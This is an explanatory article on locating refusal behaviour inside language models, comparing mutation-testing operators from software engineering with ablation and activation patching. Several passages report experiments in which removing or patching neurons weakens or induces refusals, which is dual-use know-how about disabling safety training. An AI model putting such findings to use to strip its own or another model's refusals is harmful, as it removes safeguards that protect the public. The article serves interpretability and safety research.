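# Mutation operators, ablation and activation patching as ways to locate safety behaviour in neural networks

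## What does it mean to locate a refusal inside a network?

Companies train large language models to turn down some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. It is one of the easier safety behaviours to study because a reader can usually recognise it at a glance. Localisation means trying to find the parts of a model that a behaviour depends on. Researchers usually do this by altering a part, running the model again and seeing what has changed.

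Locating refusal could help engineers preserve it when they adapt a model to a new task. Adapting a model often involves training it a little further, which can weaken its refusals even when the new training data is harmless. If refusal depended on a small, known part of the model, an engineer could hold that part fixed during the extra training. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether current methods find such a part reliably, with discouraging results.

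### The network as a running sum

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would fit next. The model picks a token based on these scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer has weights, which are numbers that are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. It also has activations, which are numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular text. An experimenter can alter either the weights or the activations.

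The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each token position the model maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads and feed-forward neurons, and both add vectors to this stream. An attention head computes how much weight to give each position up to the current one, takes a weighted mix of the information there and adds the result at the current position. This is how information moves between tokens. A feed-forward neuron works at a single position. It computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion weights, has 350,208 feed-forward neurons in 36 layers. "Component" means any part that one can alter separately, whether a neuron, a head, a row of a weight matrix or a whole layer.

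Since each component only adds to the stream, its final state is a sum. For a prompt $x$, at the last position,

$$h(x) = e(x) + \sum_c v_c(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the vector that the last token starts with and $v_c(x)$ is the vector that component $c$ adds, counting each head or neuron once. For a neuron $n$ this vector is $a_n(x)\,w_n$: its activation times a fixed vector from the weights. The logits are a linear function of $h(x)$, if one sets aside a rescaling step. It follows, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, that each component makes its own direct contribution to every logit. But a component also has indirect effects, because later components compute their vectors from a stream that already contains its contribution. The direct part is simple arithmetic. The indirect part is a large share of what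 makes localisation hard.

### One word apart

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, illustrate refusal with the prompt "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and a copy that replaces "bomb" with "model". A language model with safety training will normally refuse the first and answer the second. *XSTest* (2023) tests whether models refuse too much, using 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful counterparts made by similar small edits, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person".

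The two prompts in a matched pair differ only by the edit, so the edit must have caused any difference in a neuron's activation between them. This difference is the neuron's contrast. However, an edit that makes a prompt harmful can also change its topic. The word "bomb" also relates to warfare and explosions, and a neuron that responds to those topics could show as large a contrast as one that helps to produce the refusal. Averaging over many pairs on different topics helps with this problem, but it does not show whether the model uses the difference when it refuses.

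One also needs a number for how strongly the model leans towards refusing. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, take it from the first token of the answer. Refusals tend to begin with tokens like "I" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". The refusal gap is the average logit of the first group, $R$, minus the average logit of the second, $A$:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} z_t(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} z_t(x),$$

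where $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ at the first generated position. To take invented numbers, if "I" and "Sorry" score 14 and 12 while "Sure" and "Here" score 9 and 7, the gap is 13 − 8 = 5. A positive gap predicts a refusal and a negative one predicts compliance. Because the gap is a difference of averaged logits, it is also linear in the final residual stream, so each neuron's direct contribution to it is $a_n(x)$ times a constant that one can compute from the weights.

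Researchers use a first-token score mainly to save compute. Localisation can require thousands of altered runs, and generating and judging a full answer for each would take much more. For the same reason, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used a related score, the log-odds that the next token is one that typically opens a refusal.

Still, the first token doesn't always reveal the answer, since "I" can open either "I can't help with that" or "I'd be happy to". In a model that writes out its reasoning first, the first generated token may not even be part of the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that on multiple-choice questions, Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token choice differed from its written answer 51.4% of the time. The refusal gap was much more reliable in tests by Liu and colleagues, where its sign matched the generated answer on 94–100% of harmful prompts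 in three model families.

That check covers the gap only in unmodified models, whereas localisation works by altering them. When Liu and colleagues removed the contributions of a small set of neurons in Qwen3-4B, the gap fell by more than half. Yet only 3 answers to 520 harmful prompts counted as harmful compliance, far fewer than the drop in the gap would suggest, and all 3 contained disclaimers. In 296 cases the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. In a smaller test in the same paper, 12 of 14 prompts that the model had refused flipped to compliance, which is hard to reconcile with 3 in 520. The two tests seem to have scored compliance differently. The larger one had a separate category for answers that warn about a request without helping. Either way, the neurons clearly affect how a refusal begins, but the gap alone cannot show whether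 they affect the decision to help.

### What "responsible" can mean

Someone who says a component is responsible for refusal might mean that it is necessary (refusal fails without it), sufficient (its state can produce a refusal), or specific (altering it leaves other behaviour intact). People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, give each claim a formula. Let $M$ be the average score for a behaviour in the original model, and $M_{-S}$ the average after one replaces the activations of a set of components $S$ with uninformative values. Then

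$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M}.$$

If the average refusal gap on harmful prompts falls from 5 to 2, necessity is 0.6. Sufficiency is the score that remains after replacing everything outside $S$, divided by $M$. Specificity is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effect sizes on the target and a list of control behaviours. If the alteration moves the refusal score by 3 and each of two control scores by 0.5, specificity is 3/4.

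The ratios become meaningless when $M$ is close to zero, which can happen with a gap that can be positive or negative. Specificity depends on the choice of controls. With no controls, it always equals 1, however much damage the alteration does.

A neuron can be necessary for refusal without being specific to it. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal destroys the model's ability to produce language. In Gemma-7B, removing three neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. (The paper uses "neuron" for a broader unit than the feed-forward neuron, and counts over 1.1 billion of them in a model with 72 billion weights.) A model in that state cannot write a sentence, so it cannot refuse anything. An ablation test could therefore make the three neurons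 look highly necessary for refusal, but they are also necessary for arithmetic and French, so it would be a mistake to call them refusal neurons.

A component can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a fire alarm has two buttons and either one sets it off, the alarm still works when one is removed. One test of sufficiency is to copy a component's activation from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one. Liu and colleagues did this with their set of neurons, and the model refused all six harmless prompts they tried. That is decent evidence that the neurons can start a refusal, though six prompts is not many, and it doesn't tell us whether the model has other ways to start one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to make this point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An experiment that induces refusal supports the claim that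 the intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not the claim that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. Predicting refusals from an activation supports even less, because the activation and the refusal may share an earlier cause.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together compute a behaviour. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour, and small circuits are rarely both necessary and sufficient for it.

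### A ranking, or a set

A localisation method scores each component to produce a ranking, and someone then picks a cut-off to turn the ranking into a set. The difference between a ranking and a set matters when components work jointly. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-weight model for the capital of France while removing three neurons cumulatively. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron removed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three. A ranking built by removing one neuron at a time could easily have missed these neurons.

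The list also depends on the behaviour being measured. When Liu and colleagues defined the refusal gap with a different refusal token, only 30% of the neurons they found stayed the same. They regard this as expected, since a different token defines a different behaviour. But this means they have located a tendency to open with certain words, which is narrower than refusal. Models also refuse for different reasons, sometimes because they lack the knowledge and sometimes because the request is harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared these two kinds of refusal on 213 sets of closely matched prompts, and found that they share a commitment to refuse, with features particular to each kind emerging sharply in the final layers. An experimenter who mixes the two kinds may get a list that fits neither very well.

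Prompts also matter, even when the behaviour has the same name. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that the format of a question can change how often a model refuses it, even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on the localisations themselves. They took published methods for finding "safety regions", ran each on ten sets of harmful prompts, and divided the number of components that all ten regions shared by the number that appeared in any of them. Perfect agreement would give 1. Most results fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01.

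This is a severe test, because each added prompt set can only shrink the shared part. The overlap is still far above chance. The ten regions that gave 0.29 on one model each contained the top one percent of weights, and ten random picks of that size would share almost nothing, so the methods are finding something that recurs. But when Li and colleagues removed the components that also scored highly on ordinary, harmless queries, the overlap for regions made of neurons dropped from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. The parts shared across prompt sets were disproportionately ones that the model also uses for ordinary queries, which is a milder version of the problem with the three neurons that wreck all text.

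The answer also depends on the unit being located. The methods that Li and colleagues compared look for single weights, neurons, whole layers or weights in a small add-on to the model, and there is no consensus on which unit is right. Results at different levels can seem to contradict each other. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted blocks of weights and found that refusal transferred mainly with feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, whereas the neurons that Liu and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B lie near the end. These findings could both be right, since the weights that safety training relies on most need not be the ones that act most directly on the first word. No one can therefore check the claim that refusal sits in the middle layers unless it specifies the score, the prompts and the unit.

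### Two traditions

Mutation testing comes from software engineering. Since the 1970s, testers have put small deliberate faults into a program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and checked whether the program's tests catch each altered copy, or mutant. In the late 2010s, researchers applied the idea to deep learning, using fixed rules called mutation operators to alter a model or its training.

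Interpretability research instead aims to explain what a trained network computes. Barez and colleagues trace its modern form from inspecting individual neurons in the 2010s to searching for circuits today. Two of its standard experiments are ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another.

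Blocking a neuron can help a tester judge whether a set of tests is any good, or help an interpretability researcher learn what the neuron is for. The question is whether the tester's record of which mutants stop refusing can also identify the components that refusal depends on, and how far that record would agree with the results of ablation and patching.

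## What do mutation operators change, and what were they made to measure?

Programmers check a program with a test suite, a set of inputs for which they know the right outputs. A program that passes may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to reveal its mistakes. Mutation testing helps to tell which, by counting how many deliberately faulty copies of the program fail at least one test.

### Grading a test suite

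Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers by returning $a$ if $a > b$ and $b$ otherwise. Its only test checks that the inputs 5 and 2 give 5. The mutation operator replaces one comparison sign with another.

Changing $>$ to $<$ gives a mutant that returns 2. The test fails, and testers say it has killed the mutant. Changing $>$ to $\neq$ gives a mutant that still returns 5, so it survives. But it wrongly returns 2 for the inputs 2 and 5, so a second test with those inputs would kill it. Changing $>$ to $\geq$ makes a difference only when the two numbers are equal, and then it doesn't matter which one the function returns. No test could kill this mutant, so testers call it equivalent.

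*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. Here the score is 1/2, and the second test would raise it to 2/2. Many testers divide by the total number of mutants instead, because no general procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant. The score then starts at 1/3 and can never exceed 2/3.

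The function itself was correct throughout. The mutation score measures the quality of its tests, on the assumption that tests which catch artificial faults will also catch real ones. A surviving mutant is useful mainly because it suggests a test to write. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes how Google uses mutants this way, after filtering out those its developers would probably find irrelevant.

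The $\neq$ mutant also shows a problem with using mutants to locate the parts of a program that matter. It survived even though it changed the comparison sign, the most important symbol in the function. A mutant can survive because the changed part doesn't matter or because nobody ran the right test.

### Eight ways to alter a trained network

Ordinary mutation operators work badly on neural networks, because training code is short and generic and a network's behaviour comes from its weights. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, applied a standard tool for Python code to five training programs. Of the 389 mutants it produced, 176 failed to run. They analysed 145 of the rest, and the tests killed only 50.

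Two tools with mutation operators made for neural networks appeared in 2018. MuNN had five operators, such as deleting a neuron or changing a weight. It reported how far accuracy fell, but had no rule for how large a fall counts as a kill. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defined sixteen. Eight are for pre-training mutation, which alters the training data or the training program, so the tester has to train the network again. The other eight are for post-training mutation, which alters a trained network and takes almost no computation by comparison. The networks were small image classifiers, the largest with 1.1 million weights, that sorted either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10) into ten classes.

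It helps to follow one neuron through the eight post-training operators. In a simple layer, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b).$$

A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, and no bias, the weighted sum is 5, so ReLU outputs 5.

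**Gaussian fuzzing** replaces a weight $w$ with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on $w$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight of 3 lands between 2.7 and 3.3 in 99.7% of draws. The later tool DeepMutation++ uses the same name for a different operation. *MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tool multiplies the weight by $1 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and then clips the result to between −1 and 1. A weight of 3 would become 1 even with zero noise, and any $\epsilon$ below −1 would flip the weight's sign.

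**Weight shuffling** randomly reorders the incoming weights of one neuron, so the same weights multiply different inputs. With inputs 2 and 1, swapping the weights 3 and −1 changes the output from 6 − 1 = 5 to −2 + 3 = 1.

**Neuron effect block** sets the neuron's outgoing weights to zero. The neuron still computes 5, but the next layer receives nothing from it.

**Neuron activation inverse** flips the sign of the sum before the activation function. The 5 becomes −5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the operator has the same effect as blocking whenever the sum is positive. When the sum is negative, the operator switches on a neuron that would have been silent. A sum of −5, for example, gives 0 in the original neuron and 5 in the mutated one. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the operator as inverting the sign of the activation value. Taken literally,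 that would send −5 to the next layer when the sum is 5, so it is worth checking which version a tool implements.

**Neuron switch** exchanges two neurons in a layer. If one outputs 5 and the other outputs 1, the next layer now gets 1 where it used to get 5, and vice versa. The outgoing weights have to stay in place, because moving them along with the incoming weights would only relabel the neurons, and the network would compute the same thing as before.

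The last three operators act on whole layers. **Layer deactivation** removes a layer's effect on its input, as if the layer had been deleted. **Layer addition** inserts a new layer or a second copy of an existing one. Both work only where the input and output are the same size. **Activation function removal** removes $f$ from every neuron in a layer, so a sum of −5 passes through as −5 instead of 0.

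Some of these changes have no effect on a network's output, just as changing $>$ to $\geq$ can leave a program's behaviour the same. For example, adding a second ReLU straight after the first leaves every number unchanged. When Kim and colleagues ran DeepMutation++'s layer removal on a digit classifier, the only layers of the right shape were dropout layers, which have an effect only during training, so all the mutants gave identical answers.

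### Counting classes

Ma and colleagues could not simply carry over the old mutation score. If one wrong answer is enough to kill a mutant, a test set with thousands of images will kill nearly all of them, and every large test set will look excellent. So they counted classes. A test image kills a class for a given mutant if the original network puts the image in that class correctly and the mutant does not. For a set of mutants $M$ and a set of classes $C$,

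$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{m \in M} k(m)}{|M| \times |C|},$$

where $k(m)$ is the number of classes that the test set kills for mutant $m$. With ten classes and two mutants, one of which loses three classes and the other seven, the score is 10/20, or 0.5.

To check the score, they compared test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes with test sets in which a single class supplied about 80% of the images. The even sets scored higher every time, as expected. The score can also be computed for each class separately. On the smallest digit classifier, images of the digit 3 scored 6.25% out of a possible 10%, the lowest of any digit, which suggests the test set needs more or harder 3s.

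The weakness that Ma and colleagues describe localising this way is in the test data, not in any neuron. DeepMutation++ (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. It can identify the vulnerable segments of an input such as an audio recording, but these are also locations in the data rather than in the network.

The class score would also be too coarse for refusal. Refusing and complying are the only two classes, so $k(m)$ could only be 0, 1 or 2, which is too few values to distinguish between hundreds of thousands of neurons.

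In DeepMutation, Ma and colleagues also discarded any mutant that misclassified more than 20% of the test images the original network had classified correctly. They wanted mutants that behave much like the original, because a badly damaged network fails almost any test and so can't be used to distinguish a good test set from a poor one. An extreme example of these "trivial" mutants, as testers call them, would be Gemma-7B with three neurons removed, which could no longer produce language.

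This filter could discard the most informative result of an experiment on refusal. If the test set contained only harmful prompts, a mutant that had stopped refusing altogether would have an error rate of 100% and would be filtered out. Filtering on harmless tasks would make more sense, because it would remove the models that can no longer write and keep the ones that have lost only their refusals.

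Ma and colleagues use their operators to disturb the network and check whether the tests detect the change. They also state that they did not intend the operators to simulate human faults. At this stage, nobody was claiming that blocking a neuron shows what it is for.

### When does a difference count?

A program gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, but two networks trained on the same data will usually disagree on some inputs, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. This is a serious problem for pre-training mutation, because the mutant comes from a new training run and its answers might have changed even without the mutation.

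Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing groups of networks instead of single ones, and Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) built the idea into *DeepCrime*. Unlike DeepMutation, DeepCrime takes its operators from real faults. The three researchers derived 35 operators from published collections of mistakes people had made when building networks, and implemented 24 of them. These include giving training data the wrong labels, deleting some of it, setting the learning rate too low and choosing a different loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce).

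To decide whether a test set kills a mutant, DeepCrime trains the original program 20 times and the mutated program 20 times, and measures the accuracy of all 40 networks. The mutant counts as killed if

$$p < 0.05 \quad \text{and} \quad d \geq 0.5.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread among runs. Suppose the originals average 99.0%, the mutants average 98.8%, and runs of either kind vary by about 0.2 points. Then $d$ is 1 and $p$ is well under 0.05, so the mutant counts as dead, although many single pairs of networks would not have shown the difference.

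The mutation score also changes, because most of the operators have a setting, such as the percentage of data to delete. The score divides the range of settings that the test set kills by the range that the training data kills. In an example from the DeepCrime paper, the training data kills every deletion above 5% and the test set kills every deletion above 25%. With a maximum of 99%, the score is 0.74/0.94, or 0.79. The score leaves out settings that the training data cannot kill, because they probably produce a model equivalent to the original.

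The statistical rule is better than a fixed threshold. Jahangirova and Tonella took the mildest setting of neuron effect block that their statistical test killed on one digit classifier. A rule that required accuracy to fall by at least one percentage point killed it in only 36% of runs. But the statistical rule's result still depends on which networks were trained. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 unmutated copies of a digit classifier, split them into two halves, and repeatedly applied DeepCrime's test to 20 networks from each half. The test wrongly reported a mutant 6% of the time.

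I would not hold that against DeepCrime, since a test at the 5% level is bound to give about this many false alarms.

When Tambon and colleagues created real mutants by deleting about 12% of the training data, the test killed the mutant in 47% of draws, so two careful testers could easily reach opposite verdicts. The verdict was always the same only at the largest deletion, about 31%. Tambon and colleagues recommend reporting the probability of a kill instead of a yes or no.

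DeepCrime's operators cannot locate anything inside a network by themselves, because retraining changes all the weights. Researchers who use other methods to locate behaviour still need to state a criterion for a kill, as DeepCrime does, and should know how often that criterion would be met by chance.

### Gentler mutants

Post-training mutation avoids retraining, but it has its own randomness because most of the operators choose their targets at random. In one case, Kim and colleagues used DeepMutation++'s activation inverse operator to make two mutants of the same digit classifier, and the mutants' accuracies differed by 44.23 percentage points. When they applied the operator once to each of two classifiers trained with the same code and data, the difference was 62.86 points.

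They then made 20 mutants of one network with each operator and measured the share of training inputs on which some mutants were right and others wrong. For the digit classifier, this share was 0.28% with Gaussian fuzzing, 33.07% with neuron effect block and 99.97% with activation inverse. An input counts even if only one of the 20 mutants differs from the rest, so these figures exaggerate how much a typical pair would differ, but the difference between the operators is still very large.

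Their own tool, MuFF, has two new operators that weaken a signal without reversing it. The weight inhibitor picks a random share of the weights and shrinks each one:

$$w' = w(1 - \lambda), \qquad 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1.$$

The neuron inhibitor picks random neurons and shrinks their outgoing weights in the same way. At $\lambda = 0.2$ a weight of 3 becomes 2.4, and at $\lambda = 1$ it becomes 0, which resembles neuron effect block. No value of $\lambda$ can flip a weight's sign or increase its magnitude.

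MuFF also checks whether it has made enough mutants to trust their average. It starts with 20 separately trained originals and makes one mutant from each. If the accuracies have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the relative standard error for $N$ mutants is

$$\text{RSE} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{N}}.$$

MuFF accepts the average accuracy of its mutants once the standard error is below 5% of the mean, and otherwise adds 20 more mutants, up to 100. If the mean accuracy is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the error is 5.6% with 20 mutants, which is too high, and 4.0% with 40, which passes. The check establishes that the average is stable, but the individual mutants still differ from one another as much as they did before.

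The tool then searches for the weakest change that still gets the mutants killed. It tries the middle of the range for $\lambda$, then moves to smaller values if the mutants are unstable or the data kills them, and to larger values if they survive. This search assumes that a larger $\lambda$ always does more damage, which is plausible for most networks but not guaranteed.

Kim and colleagues judge the result by its sensitivity, a measure they take from DeepCrime. They compare the full test set with a weak one that leaves out the inputs best able to expose a faulty model. For classifiers, these are the inputs on which the original has low confidence:

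$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{strong}} - \text{score}_{\text{weak}}}{\text{score}_{\text{strong}}}.$$

If mutants are useful for grading tests, the weak set should score much lower. In the original DeepCrime experiments on digits, DeepCrime's score fell from 1.00 to 0.12 with the weak set, a sensitivity of 88%. DeepMutation++'s score fell only from 0.059 to 0.051, a sensitivity of 14%. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with MuFF included, and gave DeepMutation++ the benefit of the new search and stability check. These are the average sensitivities over each tool's operators:

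| Task | DeepMutation++ | DeepCrime | MuFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.87% | 84.64% | 100.00% |
| Speaker recognition | 6.81% | 46.89% | 91.52% |
| Direction of gaze | 0.87% | 26.33% | 28.92% |
| Steering a simulated car | 40.04% | 50.00% | 88.75% |

MuFF scores highest on all four tasks, but the averages inflate the tools' results in different ways. They leave out operators that produced no stable, killable mutants, so DeepMutation++'s 40% on steering is based on two operators out of eight. MuFF gets 100% whenever the weak set yields no usable mutants. In preliminary runs on gaze and steering, this sometimes happened because none of the mutants were stable, in which case the score looks more like a missing measurement.

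Among single operators tested on digits, Gaussian fuzzing reached 96.78%, while shuffling, blocking, inverting and switching all stayed below 2%. This supports Kim and colleagues' explanation that the older operators are too disruptive. Jahangirova and Tonella had found something similar. On one digit classifier, blocking 5% of the neurons produced a killable mutant and blocking 10% produced a trivial one. On one of the photograph classifiers, the figures were 0.5% and 1%.

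Speed is the main attraction of post-training mutation. MuFF took 339 seconds per mutant on average, compared with 23 for DeepMutation++ and 20,545 (almost six hours) for DeepCrime. Recent work tries to keep this speed while making the mutants more like real faults. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) trained a separate network to predict how a DeepCrime mutation would change a model's weights, so they could apply the change without retraining.

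### What randomness does to a ranking

The 44-point gap is a nuisance for testers, but it may help someone trying to locate a behaviour. Activation inverse picks neurons at random, but flipping their signs is deterministic, so the gap must come from which neurons it picked. Some sets of neurons evidently matter far more than others. Averaging over random picks discards this information and gives a score for the operator instead of for any neuron.

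Recording which neurons were picked would help, but the usual number of mutants is much too small for ranking neurons. Ma and colleagues altered 1% of the neurons in each mutant and made 50 mutants per operator. If the picks are independent, the chance that a given neuron is never picked is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. That is fine for grading a test set, but a ranking would omit most of the network. Even a neuron that was picked shares its result with all the others altered in the same mutant.

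MuFF also averages over 20 separately trained networks, which doesn't work for ranking individual neurons because their order within a layer is arbitrary. The seventeenth neuron in one network may not correspond to the seventeenth in another. Ahmed and colleagues had to preserve the matching between original and mutant neurons before they could compare weights. A ranking of neurons therefore has to come from a single trained network. This isn't a problem for a released model such as Qwen3-4B, because people want to understand that particular network.

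The obvious remedy is to choose the component in advance and mutate it alone. Blocking a chosen neuron, inverting it, and shrinking all its outgoing weights by a fixed factor are then deterministic, so repeating any one of them on the same prompt gives the same refusal gap. Fuzzing and shuffling still need a random draw, and switching needs a second neuron to swap with.

That remaining noise can easily put neurons in the wrong order. Suppose that fuzzing neuron A lowers the refusal gap by 1.0 on average and fuzzing neuron B lowers it by 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between draws for each. These numbers are invented but not extreme. If the noise is normally distributed, B will rank above A about 39% of the time with one draw each. Averaging 25 draws for each neuron reduces this to about 8%.

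Random variation between draws distorts the top of a long ranking most. If none of the roughly 350,000 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B had any average effect, but single draws varied by the same 0.5, the largest fall in the gap would be about 2.3, more than twice the true effect of neuron A. Someone who fuzzed each neuron once and kept the top hundred would mostly select neurons that ranked high by chance. Repeating the experiment with fresh noise would reveal this, because those neurons would drop down the list while A stayed roughly where it was.

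## Can mutants point to a place in a network?

Software engineers also use mutants to find a bug that they already know exists. Suppose a program fails at least one test and nobody knows which line causes the failure. An engineer can mutate each line in turn, run all the tests on every mutant and note which results change. The engineer then scores each line based on those changes and reads the lines from the highest score to the lowest. This technique, called mutation-based fault localisation, produces a ranked list of places, which is also what someone looking for refusal in a network wants.

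### Repairing the bug or resembling it

The two main scoring formulas, MUSE and Metallaxis, can be written in the same notation. Let $M(s)$ be the set of mutants of a line $s$. The original program fails $n_f$ tests and passes $n_p$. A mutant $m$ changes the outcomes of $f_m$ of the failing tests and $p_m$ of the passing tests.

Moon, Kim and colleagues, in *Ask the Mutants*, start from the observation that people usually repair a program by changing the faulty line. Mutating that line should therefore turn failing tests into passing ones more often than mutating a correct line does. Mutating a correct line should mostly break tests that used to pass. Their method, MUSE, scores each line by

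$$\text{MUSE}(s) = \frac{1}{|M(s)|}\sum_{m \in M(s)}\left(\frac{f_m}{n_f} - \alpha\,\frac{p_m}{n_p}\right).$$

Here a change means that a failing test now passes or a passing test now fails. Programs are easier to break than to fix, so the weight $\alpha$ makes the two terms equal on average over all the mutants.

Their example is a function that should store the larger of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, but begins by storing $-x$ instead of $x$. It fails two of its five tests. Each of its six lines gets two mutants. One mutant of the faulty line happens to restore $x$, so both failing tests pass, nothing else changes, and the mutant contributes 2/2 = 1. The other fixes neither failing test and breaks one of the three passing tests, so it contributes $-\alpha/3$. Over all 12 mutants, 3 results go from fail to pass and 19 from pass to fail, so $\alpha$ is (3/2)/(19/3), or about 0.24, and the second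 mutant's contribution is about −0.08. The faulty line's score is the average of its two contributions, (1 − 0.08)/2 = 0.46, and the next highest line scores 0.09.

Papadakis and Le Traon, in *Metallaxis-FL*, assume instead that faults on the same line behave alike. A bug is much like a mutant that somebody made by accident, so mutants of the buggy line should mostly affect the tests that the bug makes fail. Their formula is

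$$\text{Metallaxis}(s) = \max_{m \in M(s)} \frac{f_m}{\sqrt{n_f\,(f_m + p_m)}}.$$

This time any difference in a test's output counts as a change, even from one wrong answer to another. The expression inside the maximum is the Ochiai formula, which equals 1 when a mutant changes the output of every failing test and no passing test.

*Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon, 2016) shows how much the looser definition can matter. In a function meant to return the median of three numbers, one line returns $y$ instead of $x$. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the function returns 1 instead of 3. The line's mutants add 1 to $y$ or subtract 1 from it, and return 2 and 0. Both answers are still wrong, but they differ from the original 1, and each mutant also changes the output of one passing test. Metallaxis gives the line $1/\sqrt{2}$,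 or 0.71, the highest score in the program. No mutant in the program makes the failing test pass, so all 13 lines tie at zero under MUSE.

The two formulas also combine a line's mutants differently, one by taking the mean and the other by taking the maximum. Useless mutants lower the mean. If the faulty line in Moon and colleagues' example had eight more mutants like its useless one, and $\alpha$ stayed the same, its score would fall from 0.46 to 0.03, below the runner-up's. The maximum would stay at 1, since one revealing mutant is enough. But taking the maximum also makes lines with many mutants more likely to score high by chance.

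MUSE ranked the faulty line first for 7 of the 14 mostly planted bugs that Moon and colleagues tried. Real bugs have been harder to locate. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues tested MUSE and Metallaxis on 30 real bugs in common command-line programs. Metallaxis put a faulty line in the top ten for 15 bugs and MUSE did so for 14. But when MUSE missed, it often ranked hundreds of lines above the faulty one. On average, a programmer would have had to read 37% of the code to find the bug with MUSE and 18% with Metallaxis.

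Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, compared seven methods on 3,242 planted bugs and 323 real ones. On the real bugs, a programmer using MUSE would have to read about 21% of the program on average, compared with 8% for Metallaxis and 4% for DStar, which needs much less computation and only counts which lines run during failing and passing tests. Pearson and colleagues explain that MUSE is very accurate when a single mutation can undo the bug, which is common for planted bugs but very rare for real ones. Metallaxis came closest to the faulty code on a typical real bug, but a few very large misses made its average much worse.

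### Finding the faulty layer

In *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to neural networks with a tool called deepmufl. It takes a trained network and test inputs, and counts the inputs the network gets right as passing tests and those it gets wrong as failing tests. It then applies 79 mutation operators to the network's layers without retraining. Typical operators double or halve a neuron's weights, add 1 to its bias, or swap its activation function for another. Ghanbari and colleagues left out operators that use random values, such as Gaussian fuzzing, because the tool would then give a different ranking on every run.

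An invented example illustrates the method. An engineer trains a small network to predict whether three edge lengths will form a triangle. It has two layers of two neurons each. The second layer outputs one number for "triangle" and one for "not a triangle", and the larger number determines the prediction. The engineer has mistakenly used ReLU in this layer. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so when both sums are negative, the outputs don't show which was larger. Softmax would be correct because it turns the two sums into probabilities and keeps their order. The network gets two of six test inputs right.

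To keep the example short, each neuron gets three mutants: one with its weights halved, one with its bias halved and one with softmax in place of ReLU. Each mutant gets deepmufl's default score, $f_m/(f_m + p_m)$, which is the share of the answers it changes that were originally wrong. All six mutants of the first layer change only right answers, so they score 0. In the second layer, halving one neuron's weights changes two wrong answers and one right one, which gives 2/3. The other three halving mutants score 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2. Both softmax mutants change only wrong answers, so they score 1. The maximum score is 1 in the second layer and 0 in the first, so deepmufl correctly ranks the second layer first. Using the mean would give 0.75 and 0, and the same ranking.

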